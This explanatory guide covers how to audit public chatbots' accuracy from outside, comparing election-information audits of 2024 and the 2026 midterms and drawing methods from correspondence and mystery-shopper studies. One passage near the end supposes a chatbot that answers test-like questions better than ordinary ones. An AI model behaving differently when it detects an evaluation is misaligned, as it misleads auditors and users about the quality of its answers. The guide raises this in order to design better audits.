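# How to audit the accuracy of public chatbots from the outside

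## What is an external audit of a chatbot, and what can it show?

An external audit of a chatbot is a test of a deployed product by people outside the company that makes it. The auditors ask the chatbot questions, record its answers, and compare them with reference answers they prepared beforehand from authoritative sources, such as an election office's website. They do not see how the chatbot produces its answers. Researchers examined search engines in much the same way before chatbots became popular, and journalists, fact-checkers, civil society groups and regulators have since used the method to test products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

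The results of external audits can be hard to reconcile. Audits of chatbot answers about the 2026 US midterm elections reported failure rates from 0%, in States United's *AI and Elections*, to 90%, in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Differences in audit design explain much of the gap. States United, a US pro-democracy organisation, counted only verifiable factual errors. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI on news topics, also failed answers that had a partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers to election questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

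Many people now rely on these answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. About four in ten use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share who have used chatbots at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. In a separate June survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), a quarter of Americans reported using chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

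Far fewer people ask chatbots about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, a Pew analysis of 5,273 responses, reports that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections in mid-October. A local news summary of the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), breaks down what the 427 people in that group used them for: 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. This means about 3% of all adults asked chatbots how to vote. Other surveys give far higher figures for election use. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, cite one in which two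 in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. As they describe it, that survey covered AI in general, which could include search summaries, and was not limited to this year's elections.

### What answers the question

When a voter types a question into ChatGPT, the language model is one part of the product that produces the answer. The model is a trained network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Other software puts the company's hidden instructions before the user's question, adds whatever the product has stored about that user from earlier chats, runs a web search if the model requests one, and feeds the results back to the model as more text. Filters can block the question or the answer. The interface then displays the reply, sometimes with material that the model did not write. For example, States United describes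 a banner in Claude that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service.

The same prompt may get different answers, whether two people send it or one person sends it twice. Some of this variation is chance, because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less frequent, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Other variation is systematic, because web pages change, and so do the model and its hidden instructions, often without notice. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe such systems as dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. Their being ephemeral is a particular problem for auditors, who can't find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last month if nobody asked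 it then.

Stored notes about the user can alone substantially change which sources a chatbot cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the midterms from fixed search results, and varied only the note. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Hagar ran the models inside open-source software because commercial products do not allow that degree of control, so the experiment did not measure how strongly ChatGPT's own memory affects its citations.

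An auditor has to treat each answer as one sample from many possible answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, an auditor who asks the question once will miss the error 80% of the time, and one who asks ten times will still miss it about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

Audits differ from benchmarks in this respect. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. They usually send the questions through an API, the interface that lets software query a model. This leaves out much of the product, and the format may be one that no user would choose. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. The best systems scored over 90% when they could pick from a list of answers, but 11–13% lower when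 they had to answer freely, as they would for a person asking about the news.

The line between the two is not always clear, and companies dispute it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, spent five months in 2026 using APIs to ask chatbots about false claims it was about to debunk, and found 39 major errors. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that API access was unrepresentative. These are fair points about how well the errors represent what consumers see. Google also said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's debunking articles were already online for a search tool to find. Full Fact had itself seen several chatbots correct their answers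 once an article appeared, so the retest was easier than the original test.

Google's retest is an example of an internal test. In such a test, the company can read the chatbot's hidden instructions and keep the product from changing while the test runs. Outsiders can do neither, even when they question the same product that the public uses. But they can choose questions that the company would rather avoid, and publish the answers whatever they are.

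### What counts as a good answer

Information quality means that an answer is accurate, complete, current, properly sourced and safe to act on. For example, a voter in an invented state asks for the last day to register for the November election. Registration forms sent online or by post must arrive by October 5, but people with proof of address can register in person until October 23.

| Part | An answer that fails on it |
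|---|---|
| Accurate | "October 12, online or by post." No rule, past or present, sets that date. |
| Complete | "October 5." This is right for forms, but a voter who reads it on October 8 will wrongly conclude that it is too late. |
| Current | "October 7, online or by post." That was the deadline in 2024. |
| Properly sourced | Both dates and their conditions are correct, but the link leads to a page with nothing about registration. |
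| Safe to act on | Both dates, their conditions and the link are correct, but the answer ends with advice to post the form on October 5. |

Kinds of error overlap, since an outdated date is also a wrong one, so an auditor has to decide how to count them. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found that 29% of English answers to ordinary voter questions were flawed: 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate (the figures are rounded). They say only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, could mislead voters in a way that affects their ability to vote. Yet their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, the 29% figure arguably matters at least as much as the 12%.

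Secondhand accounts of an audit can also present omissions as errors. Schaul and Duncan found that 48% of the time, chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, called this "a nearly 48-percent error rate". But the same article reports that chatbots that did name a district got it wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district.

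Some inaccurate answers are also more harmful than others. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search features. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, states that in October 13.9% of their answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, say, missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusts a date that is too late can miss the chance to register, while a date that is too early harms only people who read it after it has passed and give up.

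### What the auditor wants to establish

The simplest aim of an audit is to show that a failure occurs at all, and one well-documented case is enough. Schaul and Duncan showed that ChatGPT can invent a race when they asked it for a voter guide for an address in Missouri and it listed a US Senate seat that was not on the ballot. An auditor with this aim may pick the hardest questions and stop at the first error, as long as the record includes the prompt, the date, the product, the full answer and the evidence against it. Full Fact's article also serves this aim. It lists 39 errors one by one, which is useful to anyone who wants to fix them, but it doesn't say how many questions were asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

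To estimate how often a chatbot fails, an auditor has to define the target population (which questions, from which users, on which dates), find a sampling frame, and draw questions from it without favouring the interesting ones. The mix of questions can affect the measured failure rate more than the choice of chatbot does. Suppose a chatbot fails 40% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. An audit with equal numbers of each will report a 21% failure rate, but if only one real question in twenty is hard, users meet a failure about 4% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversy, and they warn that their results describe such higher-risk places, so their 29% figure is not a national estimate. An audit confined to voting procedures also leaves out what most of Pew's election users wanted, which was information about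 candidates and claims.

Questions used to rank products don't need to mirror real use so closely, but every product must get the same questions, in the same period and by the same route, and there must be enough questions to separate a real gap from luck. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 150 English answers to ordinary questions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. If the answers are treated as independent, two equally good models in that lower group could differ by up to about 11 points through chance alone, so these results can't rank the last four models. The gap between the top two is also too small to show which is better. Meta's chatbot is harder to compare with the others because the researchers had to question it by hand in the consumer product, while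 they reached the rest through an API.

Agreement between audits with different designs is better evidence than any single ranking. OpenAI's product did much better than Anthropic's in this study and in those by Forum AI and IFPG, although the questions, criteria and dates all differed. Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. IFPG's figures for wrong or outdated voting information were one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the IFPG study has covered 151,872 answers so far.

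An auditor who wants to measure change over time has to keep the test the same. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, runs a standardised test of ten chatbots every month, and reported that the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. States United also compared two rounds, and its error rates fell from 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. But the earlier round covered three questions in six states, and the later one covered a wider set of questions in three states. The chatbots may well have improved, but that effect cannot be separated from the effect of changing the test.

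To test whether some users get worse service, an auditor needs matched pairs, which are two prompts or two user accounts that differ in only one feature. De la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions in English and Spanish, and the share of accurate and complete answers dropped from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, falling for every model. Language is the likely cause, since the states, questions and month were the same. The study's unrepresentative choice of states affects this comparison far less than it affects the 29% figure. States United tried to compare a private browser session with a Google account whose browsing history suggested that its user doubted election results. Partway through, Google began replacing its written summaries with bare lists of links. The private session had begun days before the switch, but all 79 answers to the sceptic's account came on or after that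 day, so the effect of the account can't be separated from the effect of the new format. Switching between the two in random order from the start would have exposed both to the same change.

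## What do correspondence and mystery-shopper studies teach?

Employers, doctors and public officials may behave better when they know someone is testing them, so researchers have long approached them in disguise. In a correspondence study, researchers write letters or job applications from invented people and vary one feature, such as the sender's name. They randomly choose which version each recipient gets, then compare the replies.

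In a mystery-shopper study, researchers first define good service, then write a script and train someone to follow it. The tester calls or visits as an ordinary customer and records the service soon afterwards. Most correspondence studies look for unequal treatment, while most mystery-shopper studies measure quality, and a chatbot audit may need to do both.

### Letters that differ in one detail

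Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested whether US employers treat Black and white applicants differently. They took real CVs from job-search websites, removed the names, and swapped Boston schools and employers for Chicago ones, or the reverse, so that the CVs no longer matched real job seekers. They used birth certificates to find first names that were far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many did not read as Black. For most job ads they sent two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly chose which CV in each pair got a Black-sounding name.

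Two economists sent 4,870 CVs in reply to more than 1,300 job ads. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The economists assigned the names at random, so the rest of the CV can't explain the gap. They acknowledge that they measured callbacks rather than job offers, and that some employers may not have noticed the race a name was meant to signal.

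The pattern is hard to see in single cases. For 83% of the ads, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white applicants for 111 ads and the Black applicants for 46. A reporter who tested only one of those 46 employers would have concluded the opposite of the general finding.

*What Do I Need to Vote?* (White, Nathan and Faller, 2014) is the closest precedent for an election audit of chatbots because it used the method on people who answer voters' questions. On September 4, 2012, the researchers emailed local election officials in 48 US states. Some emails mentioned voter ID laws and asked what the sender needed to do to vote. Others asked whether people have to vote in a primary before they can vote in the general election. The senders' names were José Martinez, Luis Rodriguez, Greg Walsh and Jake Mueller. The researchers paired similar jurisdictions within each state and randomly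 chose one in each pair to receive an email from a sender with a Latino name.

Research assistants scored the replies about voter ID against each state's rules as they stood on the day of the emails, because courts were still changing some of those rules. The assistants did not know the sender's name or the purpose of the study. Two of them read each reply, and they disagreed about its accuracy in 23% of cases. In nearly half of those cases, the reply contained nothing false, but one assistant considered it too general or too narrow.

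The counts that White and colleagues published for the voter ID question yield three quite different error rates:

| Criterion for failure | Latino names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was inaccurate (share of replies) | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| The reply was not fully accurate (share of replies) | 49.5% | 45.0% |
| No fully accurate reply came (share of emails delivered) | 67.3% | 61.2% |

By the first criterion, election offices were nearly faultless and treated everyone much the same. But they more often failed to reply to Latino senders or sidestepped their questions, for instance by asking them to phone the office. A chatbot audit that counts only false statements will miss similar failures, such as a chatbot declining to answer. The question about primaries was less useful for measuring accuracy because the right answer was "no" in every state, and practically every official who replied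 got it right.

### Scripted calls and visits

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, measured the quality of a telephone helpline in *Medicare* (2004). Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. GAO started from the helpline's 100 most frequent topics and wrote 20 questions, with answers from Medicare's website. The agency that runs Medicare reviewed the questions and confirmed the answers. GAO then picked six of the questions and asked each one 70 times in July 2004, at random times that matched the helpline's usual pattern of calls. The agency knew GAO would call, but not when or which six questions it would ask.

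Of the 420 calls, 61% got an accurate answer, 29% an inaccurate one and 10% none. Most of the unanswered calls were cut off or transferred to an office that was closed. Accuracy varied greatly by question. Staff were right 81% of the time about whether someone with private top-up insurance could have a drug discount card, but only 20% of the time about who qualified for a $600 credit, because answering that question required consulting two documents. Without the $600 question, overall accuracy would have been 69%. One staff member misread a rule that patients need enough "trunk strength" (upper-body strength) to qualify for a power wheelchair, and told the caller that Medicare required enough space in the trunk of the car.

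The agency objected that GAO had counted incomplete answers as wrong. GAO replied that the right answer to four of the six questions had only one element, so it could not be given incompletely. The other two answers had two elements each. On wheelchairs, for example, staff had to mention that a doctor must prescribe one and that the patient pays part of the cost, which came to at least $1,000. GAO could defend its scoring in this detail because it had written down the required elements for every question.

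Medicare's own monitoring found much higher accuracy. In April 2004 a subcontractor that listened in on real calls rated about 94% of them accurate. A similar dispute followed in 2006, when GAO made 500 calls with five questions and got accurate and complete answers about two-thirds of the time. The White House (2006) countered that Medicare's monitoring of real calls showed 93% accuracy. This time GAO had counted incomplete answers separately. They made up only about 3% of calls, and another 5% went unanswered. Accepting the incomplete answers and leaving out the unanswered calls would have raised GAO's figure only to about 73%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from harder questions or stricter judging. In 2004, at least, the monitors' checklist did not specify what made an answer accurate, so outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. However, a random sample of real calls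 reflects what people actually ask, which GAO's six questions did not. GAO warned that its results did not describe calls in general.

Health researchers call mystery shoppers standardised patients. In *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2018) trained 24 local people to present one of four versions of tuberculosis to private doctors and other healers in Mumbai and Patna. Field staff had first mapped both cities street by street to list every private provider, and the researchers sampled from this list. In the simplest version, the patient complained of two to three weeks of cough and fever, and the provider passed by ordering a chest X-ray or sputum test or by referring the patient to someone else. Supervisors questioned the standardised patients within an hour or two of each visit.

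Providers managed the case correctly in 37% of 2,602 visits, and those with medical degrees did so in 54% of theirs. These figures are generous, because the researchers did not penalise unnecessary or even harmful drugs. They also sent a second tester with the same complaint to 109 providers in Patna. On any given decision, such as whether to order an X-ray, the provider made the same choice both times, right or wrong, in about 75% of cases. Much of a provider's performance was therefore stable, but a single visit could still mislead.

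### Hidden differences between testers

Before researchers relied on paper applications, they often sent pairs of people to job interviews, one Black or Hispanic and one white. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised these studies in the early 1990s, and Bertrand and Mullainathan recount the main objections. Researchers matched the two testers on height, age, dress and manner of speaking, and coached them for days, but two people still differ in countless ways that an interviewer may notice and researchers may miss. A difference in charm, for example, could make a study show discrimination where none exists or hide real discrimination. Because researchers could afford only a few pairs, one mismatched pair could largely determine the result. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, and a tester who expects to be treated badly may interview differently. In one project,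 the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination.

Paper applications avoid these problems, but Heckman and Siegelman raised a subtler one, which is that the direction of the gap between groups can depend on how good the researchers made the CVs. A CV shows only part of what matters to an employer, who has to guess the rest. Suppose that ability varies around what the CV suggests in a bell curve. The chance that an applicant meets the employer's standard is then Φ((x − c)/σ), where x is the ability that the CV suggests, c is the standard, σ is the spread of the bell curve and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that two groups have identical CVs and the same average ability, but the spread is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If the CVs are one unit below the standard, 16% of group A and 25% of group B will meet it, so an employer who goes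 by these chances will favour group B. If the CVs are one unit above the standard, the figures are 84% and 75%, and the same employer will favour group A.

The economist David Neumark later showed how to correct for this when a study also varies the quality of the CVs. In the formula, one extra unit of quality raises (x − c)/σ by 1/σ, so callbacks respond more weakly to quality in the group with the wider spread. If employers value the same qualification equally in both groups, the researcher can compare the two responses to estimate the ratio of the spreads, then remove the effect of the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied quality, and their stronger CVs raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% under white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% under Black names. Neumark applied the correction to their data and still found discrimination.

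Both problems have counterparts in chatbot audits. If a chatbot serves one group of users worse only on hard questions, an audit of easy ones will find no gap, so an auditor who compares groups should vary the difficulty. Prompts can also differ in more ways than the auditor intended. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined pairs of tweets that earlier researchers had used to test language models for bias against African American English. Crowdworkers had rewritten tweets from that dialect in standard English, but they had also made them more formal, and in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. If a model reacts worse to the originals, the swearing may be the reason.

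### What carries over to chatbots

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms the same way. Harvey and colleagues summarise the idea as sending a system many different inputs and measuring whether it works equally well for different groups of people. They did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in less prestigious English dialects, and that typos made the problem worse.

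In a chatbot audit the script becomes a fixed prompt, which the auditor should try out beforehand, as GAO did with its questions. The script also has to cover follow-up questions. Standardised patients learn how to answer the questions a doctor may ask, and a chatbot may ask which state a voter lives in. If one tester replies with a county and another with a full address, they are running different tests. Small changes in a script can change the results a great deal. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in China in which testers reported the symptoms of a viral sore throat, which does not call for antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits, but in only 14% when the tester indicated that they would buy their medicine elsewhere, which removed the doctor's profit from the sale.

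Randomisation protects a comparison from differences that the auditor hasn't thought of. In Mumbai, researchers randomly chose whether a tester visited a clinic in the morning or the evening, and providers turned out to do worse in the evening. Chatbot auditors should randomise the order of products and prompts for the same reason. States United did not do this when it compared a private session with a sceptic's account.

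A disguise meant to signal something about the user works only if the recipient notices the signal. So Bertrand and Mullainathan first tested their names on strangers, and White and colleagues ran a preliminary survey in which more than 96% of people read the names' ethnicity as intended. An auditor posing as, say, an elderly voter should check that people who read the prompt get that impression.

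Chatbot audits can use the scoring methods from these studies almost unchanged. An election office could confirm the reference answers before an audit begins, as the Medicare agency did for GAO. This would make the answers harder to dispute later. Auditors can also hide the chatbot's name from raters, as White and colleagues hid the sender's name.

Health care researchers have also had to choose between averaging over doctors and averaging over patients. Kwan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a village with two doctors, one with a quality score of 0 and one with 100. The average doctor scores 50, but if a share *s* of patients goes to the better one, the average patient receives care that scores 100 × *s*. Similarly, suppose one chatbot handles 80% of all questions and fails on 10% of them, while another handles 20% and fails on 40%. The average failure rate of the two products is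 25%, but users meet a failure 16% of the time. An audit that gives every product equal weight would report 25%. Such an average is a poor measure of what users experience unless the products are about equally popular.

### What is different about chatbots

A chatbot auditor can repeat a test many times at almost no cost. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer a hundred copies of the same CV under alternating names without revealing the experiment, so they can't tell whether any of the 46 employers who favoured Black applicants really preferred them or called one applicant over another by chance. A chatbot auditor can send two versions of a prompt a hundred times each and find out whether the product treats them differently on that one question.

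Repeating a prompt is easy, but it can make an audit look more thorough than it is. GAO called a helpline with roughly 2,000 staff, so 70 calls with the same question sampled the knowledge of many people. Seventy runs of one prompt all go to the same chatbot, so they measure how often it fails on that prompt but show almost nothing about how it does on others. To learn that, the auditor needs more questions.

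In a study of many people, the recipients also have to respond independently. White and colleagues dropped Virginia from their analysis because some officials there had received several of the emails, and Minnesota because officials had talked to each other about them. With a chatbot, one test question can affect the answer to the next through the conversation so far or through stored notes about the user. Auditors can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each question with memory switched off, unless they want to study memory.

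An update can change all of a chatbot's answers at once, so if the company updates it halfway through an audit, the auditor has tested two different products. By comparison, if one doctor in Mumbai retrains, the city's average hardly moves. Medicare's helpline was closer to a chatbot because its staff read from shared scripts, which the agency could correct for all of them, but staff still differed in whether they found the right script and understood it.

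Finally, the provider may recognise a test. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians detected about 3% of standardised patients in the three studies that gave a rate. Researchers can also ask doctors afterwards whether any patient seemed suspicious. A chatbot company, by contrast, can log every prompt and the account that sent it, and hundreds of near-identical questions in an hour are unlikely to come from an ordinary voter. The company has no obligation to tell the auditor if it notices the test.

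In India and China, standardised patients visited doctors, and survey teams later presented the same case to those doctors openly, as an exercise. Kwan and colleagues (2019) report that the doctors did far better in the exercise than they had in practice. If a chatbot gives better answers to questions that look like a test, an audit will likewise overstate the quality that users get. An auditor can check for this by sending some of the questions from ordinary accounts over several days and comparing the answers with those from the bulk test.

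Companies can also prepare for questions they have seen before. In an Indian trial of a training course for health workers, the researchers did not tell the trainers which illnesses the standardised patients would present, so the trainers could not tailor the course to those illnesses. Auditors who plan a second round can get similar protection by keeping some questions unpublished and out of the first round, since a company may store any question its chatbot receives.

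## What have election audits found, and why do their error rates differ?

AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, two European organisations that investigate algorithms, ran one of the earliest election audits of a chatbot in late 2023. They asked Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. They found errors and evasive answers in many of its replies and called the problem systemic, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, an Oxford study of the 2024 UK general election. Auditors disagree about whether an evasive answer is a failure, which is one reason their error rates are hard to compare.

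### The audits of 2024

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a January 2024 test of five models by more than 40 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts. The AI Democracy Projects, a joint effort of the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, organised the test. Teams of experts typed in 26 questions that a voter might ask, and software sent each one to all five models through their APIs. The teams checked the 130 answers against their own knowledge and web searches, then voted on whether each was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

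An answer counted as inaccurate if more than half of the team voted that it was, and 51% of the answers met that test. If one expert's vote had been enough, the figure would have been 63%. Tied votes also counted in the chatbot's favour. When a team asked how to vote by text message in California, the model Mixtral began its answer with "¡Hablo español!" Two of the four experts called this biased because it implied that someone asking about a discredited way to vote spoke Spanish. Because the vote was tied, the answer did not count as biased.

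OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about 20% of its answers inaccurate. Claude got nearly half wrong, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral got more than 60% wrong. All five wrongly answered a question about how to register to vote in Nevada. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada lets people register on election day. Here too, the error rates depended on which questions were asked. Seven teams asked where to vote, each giving a different zip code. Polling places change often, and Gemini got six of the seven wrong.

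Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, and the public used a different product, Meta AI. Meta said that when it sent the same prompts to Meta AI, most answers referred users to state election authorities. Google said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot, and that it had updated Gemini since the test. Anthropic announced a pop-up that would direct people with election questions to TurboVote, but said it would not appear through the API. OpenAI said it was committed to promoting accurate voting information. Meta's objection is a good one if the aim is to find out what its chatbot's users saw, since the panel never tested that chatbot. But Angwin and colleagues point out that other companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it.

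Researchers at the Reuters Institute tested consumer chatbots instead. In the last ten days before the UK election of 4 July 2024, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same 100 questions, once each. Forty-five questions were about voting procedures and basic facts, 48 about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and 7 about policy. ChatGPT answered correctly 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%.

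One researcher rated all the answers after discussing a sample with colleagues, and ignored small mistakes if the main answer was right. Some answers were hard to rate under this rule. For example, ChatGPT correctly named three party leaders but listed Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party weeks after he had resigned. The researchers marked the answer as wrong, but acknowledged that a more lenient rater could have called it partially correct.

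Gemini declined to answer 90 of the 100 questions, probably because Google had restricted the chatbot's answers about elections. Two of the ten answers it gave were wrong, so its error rate was 2% of all questions or 20% of the questions it answered. If refusals count as failures, its failure rate was 92%.

The gap between the American panel's 51% error rate and the roughly 20% in the UK study six months later comes mainly from which models each study counted, rather than from a large improvement in chatbots. The American average included three models with error rates above 60%. The UK study did not test two of those, and it left the third, Gemini, out of its accuracy figures because Gemini so rarely answered. The results for OpenAI's models were similar in both studies, with about 20% of answers inaccurate in January and 22% wrong or only partly correct in the summer. This closeness is partly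 luck, since the countries, questions and criteria all differed.

### The audits of the 2026 midterms

De la Fuente and colleagues' June 2026 study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is unusually well documented. The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions about local controversies for each of ten states. Seven of the ordinary questions were the same in every state, and eight concerned the state's own rules. The researchers consulted current and former election officials to make sure the questions resembled what voters ask. They asked six models every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, for a total of 2,400 answers.

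The researchers first wrote reference answers to the ordinary questions, including deadlines, exceptions and coming changes in the law. An LLM then flagged possible mistakes in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the decisions. Every model made at least one false statement. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late.

The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and affirmed it in only 4 of 300 answers. An LLM judge rated these answers, and analysts who checked 5% of its verdicts estimated its accuracy at between 92% and 100%. De la Fuente and colleagues note that the low rate of affirmation agrees with other research, citing a report by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. They also warn that the claims were famous and that journalists and fact-checkers had already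 debunked them at length.

The main text of the ISD report includes no replies from the companies. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed partnerships with Democracy Works, the nonprofit that runs TurboVote, and that the June answers may not fully reflect any improvement from these partnerships.

States United tested fewer products but used them as a voter would. In January and February 2026, two researchers questioned the free version of ChatGPT, without logging in, and Google's AI search summaries. They asked about registration, election dates, polling places, voting by mail and candidates in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They collected 402 answers, or about four for each question on each set-up. They compared every verifiable claim with official state websites and found no false ones.

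This 0% error rate is less impressive than it looks, because Google had begun to show a bare list of links, and at least 79 of the 402 answers had no text that could be wrong. States United also recorded whether answers were complete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. States United does not quote any company. When it asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the AI cited accuracy, publishers' concerns and revenue, but a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of its maker's reasons.

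The IFPG study covered many more topics. The research firm Dewey Digital put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven products. The questions concerned voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races, including their policies, backgrounds and controversies. Gardner reports that 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors.

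Gardner's summary omits who the raters were, how Dewey Digital accessed the products, and how often it repeated a question. IFPG promised a full methodology with its final report. Until outsiders can read one, the total of 151,872 answers is weak evidence of the audit's quality, because the answers could come from many different questions or from many repeats of a few.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The questions covered politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news, so the 90% failure rate for election answers is based on only some of them. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that many of the biased or inaccurate answers sounded confident, which made them more misleading.

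In October, Schaul and Duncan reported that the Washington Post had asked six chatbots (though the article names seven companies) for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county. The Post analysed just over 3,000 guides, about as many as there are counties, so each address seems to have gone to only one chatbot. This weakens any ranking of the chatbots, unless the Post assigned the addresses at random. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong congressional district for more than one address in five. For an address in Wyoming, Claude also listed two people as US Senate candidates who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

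The Post traced some mistakes to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI-generated. For instance, ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small site with the same mistake.

Amazon said it had identified the cause of Alexa's errors and had stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Google said its systems automatically check election claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, and OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond. The Post disclosed that Amazon's executive chairman owns it and that it has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity.

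The table compares the designs. For ISD it covers only the ordinary questions in English, and for IFPG only the October sample on how to vote.

| Audit | Questions | Route | Runs per question | Raters | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | 26 voter questions, chosen by experts | API | 1 | Teams of experts, by majority vote | Inaccurate | 51% |
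| Reuters Institute, June–July 2024 | 100, from election guides and fact-checks | Chatbots in default settings | 1 | One researcher | Main answer wrong or only partly correct | ChatGPT 22%, Perplexity 17% |
| States United, January–February 2026 | About 30, on voting and candidates in three states | Consumer products | About 4 | Two researchers | Any verifiable false claim | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election questions from a larger set on the news | – | – | – | Factual error; or error, bias or poor source | 36%; 90% |
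| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), June 2026 | 150, on voting in ten states | API, except Meta's chatbot | 1 | Seven analysts, after an LLM's first check | Inaccurate or outdated; or also incomplete | 12%; 29% |
| IFPG (Gardner), October 2026 | Google autocomplete questions | – | – | – | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Washington Post (Schaul and Duncan), October 2026 | A voter guide for an address in each county | – | About 1 | – | Wrong district; no district | 11%; 48% |

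### What the definitions explain

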